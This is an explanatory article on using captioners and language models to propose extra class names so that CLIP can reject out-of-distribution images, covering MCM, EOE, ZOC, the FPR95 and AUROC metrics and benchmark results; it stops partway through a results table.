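# Using captioners and language models to name unseen classes so that CLIP can reject unfamiliar images

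## Classifying with a list of names, and the images that fit none of them

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into classes, such as breeds of dog or models of car. For a long time, building one meant collecting labelled photographs of every class and training a neural network on them. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a model that OpenAI released in 2021, lets a user skip that step and type a list of class names instead. CLIP then sorts pictures into those classes.

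CLIP gives every image a name from the list, even when the list has no name for what the image shows. A known class is a class on the list, and an outlier is an image whose true class is not on it. Research papers call known classes "in-distribution" (ID) and outliers "out-of-distribution" (OOD), and they call catching outliers OOD detection. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* that CLIP and similar models are still deployed with no mechanism for recognising inputs outside their list. When tuned to accept 95% of known-class images, every detector they tried also accepted at least 51% of the 655 outliers in their new test set.

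### How CLIP picks a name

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and the text encoder turns text into a vector of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step used 32,768 of these pairs and adjusted both encoders to make the vectors of matching images and texts more similar and those of mismatched ones less similar. Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

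Classification reuses this machinery. The text encoder processes one short sentence per class, usually "a photo of a" followed by the class name. A sentence works better than a bare word partly because web captions are seldom one word long. Bare words are also ambiguous: "crane" is a bird and a machine, "boxer" a dog and an athlete. The image encoder then processes the picture, and CLIP computes the cosine similarity $s_i$ between the picture and each of the $K$ sentences. A function called the softmax turns these similarities into probabilities:

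$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

$\tau$ is the temperature. A small temperature magnifies differences, so the best match gets nearly all the probability. CLIP picks the name with the largest $p_i$.

The denominator sums over only the listed names, so the $K$ probabilities always add up to one, whatever the picture shows. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, illustrate the problem with a tree that CLIP labels as a bird. As an invented example, suppose the list is bird, dog and truck, and a photo of a tree has similarities of 0.20, 0.18 and 0.17 to the three sentences. At a temperature of 0.01, the smallest that Radford and colleagues allowed in training, "bird" gets 84% of the probability because it is the closest of three poor matches, while "dog" gets 11% and "truck" 4%.

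Lowering all three similarities by 0.10 would not change the percentages, because the softmax depends only on the differences between similarities. A picture that fits every name badly can therefore get the same probabilities as one that fits them all fairly well.

### A score and a threshold

An outlier detector computes a score $S(x)$ for each image $x$ and compares it with a threshold $\lambda$. The score is higher for images that look like members of a known class. If $S(x) \geq \lambda$, the detector keeps CLIP's label. Otherwise, it rejects the image.

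The baseline throughout this literature is the score of Ming and colleagues, maximum concept matching or MCM. It is simply the largest softmax probability over the known class names:

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_{i} \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

Their default temperature is 1, far above CLIP's own. At that setting, the tree in the example scores 0.339, barely above the one third that an even split would give. A real bird with similarities of 0.28, 0.19 and 0.17 scores 0.356. The gap is small, but a detector depends only on the order of the scores, because its threshold can be set anywhere between them.

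MCM is called "zero-shot" because it needs only the class names and a trained CLIP. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines a zero-shot detector as one that uses no images of the known classes, either in training or when it runs. A method that trains an additional network on unrelated photographs still qualifies, but one that uses even a few pictures per known class is "few-shot". The survey also defines an outlier by the user's list of classes, not by CLIP's training data. If the list includes "horse" but not "zebra", a zebra is an outlier even if CLIP saw thousands of them in training.

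Researchers usually set the threshold $\lambda$ so that 95% of known-class images pass, which requires having known-class images. Published tests use the test images themselves for this. Someone with only a list of names would have to choose $\lambda$ another way, so the published figures measure how well a score separates known-class images from unfamiliar ones but don't show how well a finished detector would perform.

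### Measuring the mistakes

Nearly every paper uses two measures, FPR95 and AUROC. FPR95 is the share of outliers that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known-class images, so lower is better. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random known-class image scores higher than a random outlier. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

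Take ten known-class images and ten outliers with these invented scores:

| Group | Scores |
|---|---|
| Known-class images | 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.81, 0.77, 0.70, 0.62, 0.40 |
| Outliers | 0.83, 0.66, 0.55, 0.45, 0.38, 0.33, 0.30, 0.25, 0.21, 0.15 |

Keeping at least 95% of the ten known-class images means keeping all ten, because nine would be only 90%. This lowers the threshold to 0.40. Four of the ten outliers score above it, so FPR95 is 40%. AUROC is the share of pairs, each made of one known-class image and one outlier, in which the known-class image scores higher. This is true of 91 of the 100 pairs, so AUROC is 91%.

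Suppose the worst known-class image had scored 0.60 instead of 0.40. FPR95 would halve to 20%, while AUROC would rise only to 93%, because FPR95 depends heavily on the few known-class images with the lowest scores and AUROC averages over all the images. The two measures can also rank methods differently. *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) split a set of food photographs into known and unknown dishes and compared MCM with the largest raw similarity. MCM had the better AUROC (91.75% against 90.79%) but the worse FPR95 (43.38% against 41.73%).

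Papers also differ on which images count as "positive" in "false positive". Ming and colleagues count known-class images as positive, so a false positive is an accepted outlier. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used test suite, counts outliers as positive. This difference doesn't affect AUROC, but read literally, it changes what FPR95 measures.

Ming and colleagues observe that CLIP's similarities mostly lie between 0.1 and 0.3, and that an outlier's best similarity is often close to that of a known-class image. A softmax can help separate the two because an outlier tends to be about equally similar to every name, whereas a known-class image is clearly more similar to one name than to the rest. On ImageNet-1K, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the largest raw similarity has an average FPR95 of 69.08% over four sets of outliers, compared with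 42.74% for MCM, which uses the softmax. The advantage depends on the list of names, and for pet breeds the raw similarity does better, at 0.14% against 1.70%.

Ming and colleagues back the softmax with a theorem as well. It assumes that for every outlier the second-best similarity, $s_2$, exceeds the average of all the similarities except the best by less than some small $\delta$. MCM then accepts no more outliers than the raw similarity does, provided the temperature is above

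$$T = \frac{\lambda (K-1)(\lambda_{\text{raw}} + \delta - s_2)}{K\lambda - 1}$$

where $\lambda$ and $\lambda_{\text{raw}}$ are the thresholds with and without the softmax. For a list of 100 ImageNet classes they estimate $\lambda \approx 0.011$, $\lambda_{\text{raw}} \approx 0.26$, $\delta \approx 0.03$ and $s_2 \approx 0.23$, which gives $T \approx 0.65$, safely below their temperature of 1. The margin is thinner than it looks. The denominator $K\lambda - 1$ is the small difference of two nearly equal numbers, and a threshold of 0.0105 instead of 0.011 would push $T$ to about 1.25. The measured improvement on the same test, 22.6 points of FPR95, is better evidence than the bound.

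### Far, near and fine-grained outliers

How hard an outlier is to catch depends on what is on the list. Cao and colleagues distinguish far outliers, which are unlike the known classes, from near outliers, which resemble some of them as a zebra resembles a horse. Fine-grained outliers belong to the same narrow kind as the known classes, for instance another species of bird. Their results for MCM show the range:

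| Kind | Known classes | Outliers | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | ImageNet-1K | iNaturalist | 30.92 | 94.61 |
| Far | ImageNet-1K | SUN | 37.59 | 92.57 |
| Far | ImageNet-1K | Places | 44.71 | 89.77 |
| Far | ImageNet-1K | Textures | 57.85 | 86.11 |
| Near | ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-20 | 5.00 | 98.71 |
| Near | ImageNet-20 | ImageNet-10 | 17.40 | 97.87 |
| Fine-grained | 100 CUB bird species | the other 100 | 83.58 | 67.51 |

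The far outliers for ImageNet-1K come from four sources. The iNaturalist set has 10,000 photographs of plants from 110 classes. SUN and Places contribute 10,000 images each, mostly of scenes, and Textures contains close-ups and patterns such as stripes.

For near outliers, Ming and colleagues built two small lists of classes from ImageNet. ImageNet-10 has ten classes, including horse, Siamese cat, sports car and container ship. ImageNet-20 has twenty classes, including zebra, timber wolf, moped and canoe, that are close to those ten in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Some, such as starfish and balloon, are only loosely related. Each list is used in turn as the known classes, with the other as the outliers. Results on such a small test can differ between papers. With ImageNet-20 as the known classes, Ming and colleagues report an FPR95 of 12.91% for MCM, while Cao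 and colleagues report 17.40%, so an improvement of a few points on this pair deserves some suspicion.

The fine-grained test uses CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Cao and colleagues chose half the species at random as known classes and used the rest as outliers. Vaze and colleagues' *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) instead groups the unknown species by difficulty into easy, medium and hard, with the hard species looking much more like the known ones. *SmoothOperator* (2026) still uses these groups.

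Surprisingly, the table shows that MCM rejects near outliers more reliably than far ones. The length of the list explains much of this. Against the same four far sets, Ming and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of 0.33% with ImageNet-10 as the list, 2.60% with ImageNet-20, 32.58% with 100 ImageNet classes and 42.74% with all 1,000. A longer list is more likely to contain a name that suits an outlier. Comparisons between kinds of outlier are fairer when the known classes stay similar, and near outliers are then much harder to reject. With all 200 CUB species as the list, MCM wrongly accepts about 7% of the far outliers. When the outliers are other birds, it accepts 84%, and a score with no information would accept 95%.

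A harder near test keeps all 1,000 ImageNet classes and uses outliers from two other sets, SSB-hard and NINCO. SSB-hard has 49,000 images in 980 categories from the larger ImageNet-21K, and NINCO has 5,879 images in 64 classes. Zhang and colleagues label both sets as near because detectors do badly on them. They found that sorting outliers by meaning was too ambiguous with 1,000 varied classes on the list.

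Some of these test sets also contain objects from the classes they are meant to exclude. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the common sets and found objects from the 1,000 ImageNet classes in 59.5% of the Places images, 41.6% of SSB-hard and 25.6% of Textures, but only 2.5% of the iNaturalist plants. Places has a category "hayfield", for example, and "hay" is an ImageNet class, so a detector that correctly accepts a hayfield is marked wrong. MCM accepts 44.71% of Places images, which is less than the share that show something on the list, so it must be rejecting some of those, and the benchmark counts each rejection as a success. Bitterwolf and colleagues made NINCO in response and checked every image by hand, which makes it the cleaner of the two near sets for ImageNet-1K.

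### Where other names might come from

MCM uses only the known class names. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, had already found that CLIP separates outliers much better when it also has their true names, but a user can rarely know those in advance. Researchers have proposed four ways to find substitute names. The first is to run a captioner, a model that describes pictures in words, on each incoming image and take candidate names from the caption. The second, used by Cao and colleagues, is to give a language model only the class names and ask it once for other things that might turn up. The third is to show some pictures to a multimodal language model, which accepts both images and text, and have it propose names. The fourth is to pick words from an existing dictionary such as WordNet.

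## Why one extra name can change the decision

All four ways of finding names assume that if CLIP is given a name that fits an outlier better than any known class does, most of the outlier's probability should go to that name, and the outlier's score should fall. Fort and colleagues tested this under the most favourable conditions, by adding the outliers' actual class names to the list.

### Giving CLIP the right names

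The main test used two collections of photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck, and CIFAR-100 has a hundred others, including fish, flowers, household devices and more vehicles. One collection supplied the known classes and the other the outliers. Without any training for the task, CLIP compared every image with all 110 names. The softmax ran over the whole list, and the score was the total probability of the known names. For a third collection, SVHN, which contains photographs of house-number digits, the only extra name was "number".

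| Known classes | Outliers | Extra names | AUROC without them (%) | AUROC with them (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | the 10 CIFAR-10 names | 69.49 | 94.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | the 100 CIFAR-100 names | 89.17 | 94.68 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | "number" | 93.05 | 99.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | "number" | 96.90 | 99.95 |

Adding ten words raised the AUROC in the first row by 25 points. The best earlier result for that pair was about 85%, from a model trained on pictures of the known classes. With the right names, CLIP came close to the score of about 96% that one of the researchers reached by sorting a few thousand of the images by eye.

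The two 94.68% figures are the same measurement. The known and outlier probabilities add up to one, so swapping the roles of the two collections turns every score $S$ into $1-S$ and leaves the AUROC unchanged. The baseline can't have used the same score, because without extra names the known probabilities add up to one for every image. The comparison therefore changes the formula as well as the names, and some of the improvement may come from the formula.

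Fort and colleagues also tried extra names that require no knowledge of the outliers, which they made by putting "the opposite of" in front of each known class name. The AUROC was 61.37% with CIFAR-100 as the known classes and 71.89% with CIFAR-10, which is better than guessing but worse than using the known names alone. A likely reason is that "the opposite of horse" still contains "horse", and few captions on the web describe what a picture doesn't show. If so, an image's similarity to the extra phrase rises and falls with its similarity to the known name. A useful extra name has to be more similar to outliers than to images of the known classes.

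*Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022), a study of how few outlier examples a detector needs, describes an even simpler addition, which is to put one generic text, "a photo of something", next to the known names. This restores some of the information that the softmax discards, because an image that fits every known name badly can now match "something" instead. But the text is equally vague about everything, so a zebra may well match "horse" better than it matches "something". A more specific name should work better for outliers like that.

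### How much probability a name takes

Suppose the known classes are horse, car and ship, and a photo of a zebra has similarities of 0.26, 0.18 and 0.17 to them. (These numbers are invented, but typical of CLIP.) At a temperature of 0.01, "horse" gets a probability of 0.9995. Adding "zebra", with a similarity of 0.30, lowers the probability of "horse" to about 0.018. Even a wrong name can lower it a lot. Adding "giraffe" instead of "zebra", with a similarity of 0.27, lowers the probability of "horse" to about 0.27.

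When one known name has nearly all the probability, adding a name with similarity $s_{\text{new}}$ leaves it with about

$$p \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{(s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{best}})/\tau}}$$

where $s_{\text{best}}$ is the similarity of the best known name. An extra name that fits equally well takes half the probability. One that fits worse by 0.05 takes less than 1%. Irrelevant names therefore cost little at this temperature: 500 of them, each 0.10 less similar than "horse", would together take about 2%.

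The extra name can be wrong, as long as it fits the outlier about as well as the best known name does and fits images of the known classes clearly worse. Cao and colleagues found cases of this when they examined which names their outliers matched. With ImageNet-10 as the known classes, their language model had generated the name "submarine", and pictures of steam locomotives matched it better than any other name on the list. With ImageNet-20 as the known classes, pictures of antelopes matched "giraffe".

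### Turning the probabilities into a score

With $K$ known names and $L$ extra ones, the softmax gives $K+L$ probabilities, and a detector has to turn them into a single score. There are three main options:

$$S_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \qquad S_{\text{max}} = \max_{i \le K} p_i \qquad S_{\text{EOE}} = \max_{i \le K} p_i - \beta \max_{k > K} p_k$$

$S_{\text{sum}}$ is the total that Fort and colleagues used. $S_{\text{max}}$ is MCM with the extra names added to the denominator. $S_{\text{EOE}}$ is the score from Cao and colleagues' method, Envisioning Outlier Exposure (EOE). It subtracts an outlier penalty equal to $\beta$ times the probability of the best-matching generated name. Their main results use $\beta = 0.25$.

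The choice matters most at high temperatures. This example compares the same zebra, now at a temperature of 1, with two photos of horses, one clear and one poor. The clear photo has similarities of 0.30 to "horse", 0.18 to "car", 0.17 to "ship" and 0.26 to "zebra". The poor photo has similarities of 0.25, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.20, in the same order.

| Score at temperature 1 | Clear horse | Poor horse | Zebra |
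|---|---|---|---|
| MCM, known names only | 0.3617 | 0.3491 | 0.3525 |
| $S_{\text{sum}}$ with "zebra" | 0.7421 | 0.7507 | 0.7316 |
| $S_{\text{max}}$ with "zebra" | 0.2684 | 0.2621 | 0.2579 |
| $S_{\text{EOE}}$ with "zebra" | 0.2039 | 0.1997 | 0.1908 |

The gap between the clear horse photo and the zebra is about 0.009 under MCM, 0.011 with "zebra" in the denominator and 0.013 with the penalty. The poor horse photo is more informative, because only the order of the scores matters. MCM scores it below the zebra, so any threshold that accepts this horse also accepts the zebra. All three scores that use the extra name rank the horse above the zebra. The penalty also moves the poor photo's score closer to the clear photo's and further from the zebra's.

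With a long list, the three scores behave very differently at this temperature. Between similarities of 0.1 and 0.3, $e^s$ only rises from 1.11 to 1.35, so every name contributes almost equally to the denominator, however well it fits. To a first approximation, $S_{\text{EOE}}$ then ranks images by

$$s_a - \beta s_b - (1-\beta)\,\bar{s}$$

where $s_a$ is the best similarity among the known names, $s_b$ the best among the generated names and $\bar{s}$ the average over all names. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives $S_{\text{max}}$, in which generated names count only through the average. One excellent match among 1,500 names barely changes an average. $S_{\text{sum}}$ has the same weakness on both sides, because it roughly compares the average similarity of the known names with that of the generated ones. The penalty is the only one of these terms that responds directly to the best generated name.

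At a temperature of 0.01, the penalty has much less effect. The best known name and the best generated name usually share nearly all the probability, so if the known name has probability $p$, the generated one has about $1-p$. The score is then about $(1+\beta)p - \beta$, which ranks images in the same order as $p$ alone.

Cao and colleagues print their formula without a temperature, which read literally means a temperature of 1. Their remark that the method reduces to MCM when there are no generated names fits this reading, since 1 is MCM's default. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (2024), which takes its extra names from a dictionary, got its best results at 0.01. Nearby values performed similarly, with an average FPR95 on the four far sets of 25.58% at 0.0032 and 25.24% at 0.0063. When results from the two methods differ, a difference in temperature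 could be a reason, as well as the source of the names.

### What the penalty adds in practice

Cao and colleagues ran their method with several values of $\beta$, which separates the effect of the names from the effect of the penalty. These are FPR95 figures in percent:

| Test | MCM | Names in denominator only ($\beta=0$) | $\beta=0.25$ | $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K against four far sets | 42.77 | 37.54 | 30.09 | 32.12 |
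| 200 bird species against the same sets | 7.10 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20, average | 11.20 | 11.45 | 9.07 | 31.30 |
| Four fine-grained tests, average | 68.72 | 65.39 | 60.52 | 55.55 |

The near test uses three generated names per known class, and the other tests use 500 names in total. On ImageNet-1K, the names alone reduce error by about 5 points, and the penalty reduces it by another 7. For bird species against far outliers, the names alone account for nearly all of the reduction in error. The approximation above suggests that this is because 500 non-bird names fit a landscape photo better, on average, than a bird photo, so even their average fit separates the two.

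A strong penalty can make detection much worse. With ImageNet-10 as the known classes and one generated name per class, FPR95 was 60.63% at $\beta = 1$, compared with 5.00% for MCM. The penalty also lowers the scores of known-class images that resemble a generated name, and FPR95 is sensitive to a small number of those. Cao and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ between 0.25 and 0.5, based on results for the test outliers. Average results on their fine-grained tests were best at 0.75, while results on the near tests in the table were best at 0.25. Someone without outliers to test on can't know which value suits their list.

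A more obvious rule is to reject an image whenever a generated name fits it better than every known name. Cao and colleagues tried a version that gives every such image the lowest possible score, $1/K$, and scores the rest with MCM. On two of three tests, its FPR95 was 100%. This can only happen if more than 5% of the known-class images also matched a generated name best. These images all get the lowest score, so a threshold that keeps 95% of the known-class images must drop to that score, which means accepting every image. The AUROC on the same tests was 73.18% and 85.39%, so the scores still separated known from unseen classes somewhat, but the rule was too coarse to use at that threshold.

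On the same three tests, the gentler scores $S_{\text{EOE}}$ and $S_{\text{max}}$ had average FPR95s of 56.37% and 58.32%. Two of the tests used ImageNet-1K as the known classes, with Textures or NINCO as the outliers. The third used one half of a set of food classes as known and the other half as outliers. The penalty in $S_{\text{EOE}}$ improved FPR95 on NINCO (from 78.05% to 73.63%) and food (from 41.04% to 37.95%), but slightly worsened it on Textures (from 55.88% to 57.55%).

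Cao and colleagues tested an "energy" score, which compares the logarithm of the known names' total with that of the generated names' total. Apart from a minus sign in the printed formula, it ranks images as $S_{\text{sum}}$ would at the same temperature. Its average FPR95 was 67.90%, the worst of these scores apart from the blunt rule. The formula doesn't specify the temperature, so this is weak evidence against summing in general. Fort and colleagues had also obtained excellent results with a sum over much shorter lists.

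### How far perfect names would go

Cao and colleagues also ran their detector with the true outlier names in place of the generated ones. The results suggest how much the detector could improve if the generated names were better.

| Known classes | Outliers | FPR95, MCM (%) | FPR95, true outlier names (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-20 | 5.00 | 0.20 |
| ImageNet-20 | ImageNet-10 | 17.40 | 0.20 |
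| ImageNet-1K | Places | 44.71 | 13.24 |
| ImageNet-1K | Textures | 57.85 | 24.29 |
| 50 food classes | 51 others | 43.38 | 11.34 |
| 18 pet breeds | 19 others | 63.92 | 29.17 |
| 98 car models | 98 others | 83.99 | 58.31 |
| 100 bird species | 100 others | 83.58 | 61.23 |

For the two small ImageNet lists, the average falls from 11.20% to 0.20%, so CLIP could already distinguish nearly all of these outliers from the known classes and needed only their names. Results for food and pets also improve a great deal. Results for birds and cars improve by 22 and 26 points, but the detector still accepts more than half of the outliers, because CLIP has trouble distinguishing such similar classes even when given their names.

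These figures are not a strict upper limit on performance. With car models as the known classes and Places as the outliers, generated names did slightly better than the true ones (an FPR95 of 0.06% against 0.07%), though both are so near zero that the difference means little. A different $\beta$ might also lower some of the figures for true names.

The Places result needs more caution because many of its images, such as the hayfields, also show a known class. Adding "hayfield" to the list takes probability from "hay", so some of the improvement from 44.71% to 13.24% may come from supplying the description that the benchmark counts as correct when both are valid. The results on the small ImageNet lists are more convincing in this respect because all their classes come from the same set of 1,000 labels.

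None of this shows that a captioner or a language model can find the right names. The true names for ImageNet-20 include "zebra", which is easy to guess from a list containing "horse", but also "starfish" and "balloon", which are much harder to guess from a list of ten animals and vehicles. The true names also include no wrong guesses, whereas a model that proposes hundreds of names to try to cover the outliers will include many that match nothing, and possibly some that match the known classes.

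## The case for captioning each image

The main argument for generating names separately for each image is that the image is the best available evidence of what it shows. A captioner shown a photo of a starfish is much more likely to propose "starfish" than a language model given only a list of ten animals and vehicles. The captioner also doesn't have to anticipate every outlier that might turn up, because it only needs some suitable words for one image at a time.

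A roughly correct caption is often enough because the extra names don't have to be exact, and CLIP compares each proposed word with the image again. With a fixed list of 500 names, all of them compete for every image of a known class, and any of them might happen to match. A list made for a single photo of a horse is unlikely to include irrelevant names such as "submarine".

Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues (2021) introduced the first system of this kind, ZOC, in *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP*. They wanted to avoid the assumption, made in Fort and colleagues' experiments, that someone already knows the outliers' names.

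### How ZOC finds its words

CLIP can compare text with an image, but it can't write text. Esmaeilpour and colleagues therefore added a decoder, a network that produces text one word at a time, on top of CLIP's image encoder. They started from BERT-large, a 24-layer language model, and gave every layer access to the image encoder's summary vector for the picture. They left both of CLIP's encoders unchanged.

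They trained the decoder on MS-COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes with captions written by people. At each position $t$ of a caption $y^*$, the decoder has to predict the next word from the picture's vector $z$ and the correct earlier words. Training minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta\left(y^*_t \mid y^*_{1:t-1}, z\right)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the decoder's adjustable numbers. This is the simplest way to train a captioner. It has a known drawback, which is that the decoder must later continue from its own words instead of correct ones, so mistakes can build up. Esmaeilpour and colleagues accepted this because they needed relevant words, not good sentences.

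For a new image, ZOC goes through four steps:

1. The decoder writes a caption, one position at a time.
2. At each position, ZOC keeps the 35 words that the decoder considers likeliest, including those that don't end up in the caption.
3. The union of all these words joins the known names, and CLIP's text encoder processes each one in the sentence "This is a photo of a ...".
4. A softmax over the whole list gives the probabilities, and the score is the total probability of the generated words.

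In the notation of the previous section, with $K$ known names followed by $L$ generated ones, the score is

$$S_{\text{ZOC}}(x) = \sum_{k=K+1}^{K+L} p_k = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i = 1 - S_{\text{sum}}(x)$$

A high score means an outlier, the reverse of the other scores so far. The printed formula has no temperature, but CLIP's small temperature is more plausible than a temperature of 1. At 1, with six known names and 200 generated ones, every image would score about 0.97, and the ranking would depend largely on how many different words the decoder produced.

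A caption with ten positions yields up to 350 words, fewer once repeats are merged. Each is a single word, so "school bus" can only be included as "school" and "bus". Many, such as "a" and "with", are not names. Esmaeilpour and colleagues keep these, arguing that they occur in every description and so can't affect the ranking. They can, because their similarity to the picture varies between images, but the effect should be slight as long as they match the picture less well than real names do.

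### Why the best caption is not enough

Ordinary captioning methods search for the single best sentence. Esmaeilpour and colleagues rejected them because one sentence isn't diverse enough. It uses only one noun for each object. Suppose "horse" is a known class and the picture shows a zebra. If the decoder ranks "horse" first and "zebra" second, the best caption adds only a name that is already on the list, and CLIP accepts the zebra as a horse. The lower-ranked words at the same position are often other names for the same object, so ZOC gives them to CLIP as well. Irrelevant words do little harm, so it makes sense to include many candidates.

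The ZOC paper's example uses a picture of a boat, with airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer and dog as the known classes. The generated words don't include "boat", but the picture still fits them better than it fits the six known names. The generated words therefore get a high total probability, and ZOC correctly rejects the picture.

Esmaeilpour and colleagues chose the number 35 because the meaningful candidates for COCO's validation images appeared within the top 35. They kept it fixed for every test, so they didn't tune it on the outliers. They write that no part of ZOC can be dropped without breaking it, but the 34 runners-up at each position could be. They never compared 35 words per position with one, so the case for diversity rests on the argument and the example.

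### Results on small images

Esmaeilpour and colleagues tested ZOC on five benchmarks of small photographs. In CIFAR-10, six classes are known and the other four are outliers. CIFAR-100 has 20 known classes and 80 outlier classes, and TinyImageNet, a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet, has 20 and 180. In CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, the known classes are the four kinds of vehicle in CIFAR-10, and the outliers are 10 or 50 kinds of animal from CIFAR-100. The figures are AUROC in percent, averaged over five random or preset choices of classes, except for CIFAR+50, which always uses the same classes.

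| Benchmark | CLIP softmax | CLIP+CAC (fine-tuned) | ZOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0 | 89.3 | 93.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.1 | 83.5 | 82.1 |
| CIFAR+10 | 94.9 | 96.5 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR+50 | 95.0 | 95.8 | 97.6 |
| TinyImageNet | 80.4 | 84.6 | 84.6 |
| Average | 87.3 | 89.9 | 91.0 |

The first column is the largest softmax probability over the known names. CAC (class anchor clustering) trains a network to place images of each known class near a fixed point for that class, and rejects images far from all of these points. CLIP+CAC starts from CLIP's weights and needs labelled photographs of the known classes.

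ZOC beats the plain softmax score on every benchmark. On CIFAR-10, when a known-class image is paired with an outlier, ZOC ranks the two in the wrong order 7% of the time, compared with 12% for the softmax score. Against CLIP+CAC, it loses on CIFAR-100, ties on TinyImageNet and leads by about one point on average, which hardly supports the paper's claim of a large margin over all competing methods. But CLIP+CAC needs labelled images for training, which a user with only a list of class names doesn't have, and performing about as well without them is a good result.

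The paper measures the difficulty of a test by its "openness", which depends only on the numbers of classes:

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times \text{known classes}}{\text{all classes in the test} + \text{known classes}}}$$

CIFAR+50 has the highest openness of the five, at 63%, and CIFAR-10 has the lowest, at 13%. Yet all three methods do much better on CIFAR+50 than on CIFAR-10. Telling animals from vehicles is easy however many kinds of animals there are, so the similarity between known and unknown classes matters more than the number of unknown classes.

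Some of ZOC's lead in the table might disappear against MCM, which is the softmax score at a temperature of 1. Esmaeilpour and colleagues computed the softmax score with CLIP's standard classification procedure, probably at its small temperature. They also report only AUROC, and *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* (2023) leaves the FPR95 entry blank when it quotes ZOC's CIFAR results as a baseline. FPR95 matters here because captioning is especially likely to give a few known-class images very bad scores.

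### What happens when the caption is right

A good caption names the unseen class when the image is an outlier, but it gives the known name or something close to it when the image belongs to a known class. A generated word that means the same as the known name then takes probability from it, which makes the image look like an outlier. A better captioner doesn't remove this problem, because a more accurate description of a known-class image contains words that compete more strongly with the known name.

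Esmaeilpour and colleagues show such a case from TinyImageNet, where "espresso" was a known class. The word wasn't in the decoder's COCO training data, so the decoder generated relevant words such as "coffee" instead. Two espresso photos still correctly got low scores, but a third got a high score because "coffee" and the other generated words received too much of the probability.

The opposite error occurred with guacamole, which was not on the list. ZOC scored two pictures of it correctly, but for a third, the known name "frying pan" outweighed the generated words. The same happened with tractors, which tended to get low scores because they resembled the known classes "school bus" and "go-kart", and with some koalas, which matched "orangutan" or "German shepherd".

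Some invented similarities show how the two errors combine. Suppose an espresso photo has a similarity of 0.27 to "espresso", 0.28 to "coffee" and 0.25 to "cup". At a temperature of 0.01, "espresso" gets 26% of the probability, so the ZOC score is 0.74. Suppose a guacamole photo has a similarity of 0.24 to "frying pan" and 0.23 to both "food" and "bowl". Its ZOC score is 0.42, so any threshold that accepts the espresso also accepts the guacamole.

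Keeping 35 words per position makes this worse. If $n$ generated words fit a picture as well as its known name does, the known name gets only $1/(n+1)$ of the probability. For a photo of a dog, the words kept at the noun's position could easily include "puppy", "hound" and "terrier", which might leave "dog" with a quarter of the probability. The variety of words that helps ZOC reject unfamiliar images, such as a zebra, therefore also makes it more likely to reject familiar ones.

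Ming and colleagues describe the simplest version of the problem, in which a generated word repeats a known name. If "bird" is a known class, a picture of a bird in a tree produces the words "bird" and "tree", and "bird" enters the softmax twice. Each copy then gets half the probability, so the known names' total is 0.5 instead of 1. They also saw this in real scores when they used ImageNet-10 as the known classes and iNaturalist plants as the outliers. Known-class and outlier scores overlapped around 0.5, and deleting generated words that exactly matched a known name reduced the overlap. ZOC already merges exact repeats when it takes the union of the two lists, but neither step catches "coffee" for "espresso" because that requires a filter that compares meanings.

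### From a few classes to a thousand

Ming and colleagues also argue that ZOC can't scale to ImageNet-1K, because COCO's captions don't cover ImageNet's categories. Esmaeilpour and colleagues had recognised this limit and planned to train on a larger collection. If a limited vocabulary were the main obstacle, a captioner with a larger one should help.

Ming and colleagues tried ClipCap, a captioner that combines CLIP's image encoder with the language model GPT-2 and was trained on a much larger collection, Conceptual Captions. A parser extracted the nouns from each caption, and the exact-match filter removed the names of known classes. With ImageNet-20 as the known classes, MCM still did better on every set of outliers. This is weaker evidence against ZOC than it seems, because the rebuilt version used only the nouns from one caption and so lacked the diversity that Esmaeilpour and colleagues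 thought essential. MCM was also nearly perfect with these known classes, so adding captions could improve the results only slightly and could easily make them worse.

*Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* reports a harder test with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its version of ZOC used LLaVA, a multimodal language model, to describe every image, and extracted the things mentioned. The descriptions were often broader than the class names, such as "dog" for an Alaskan malamute, so matching the text couldn't remove them. The researchers instead pooled all the extracted words and had ChatGPT delete those similar to an ImageNet class. The table compares the result with MCM and with the outliers' true names, using FPR95 in percent and AUROC in brackets.

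| Outliers | MCM | LLaVA's names | True outlier names |
|---|---|---|---|
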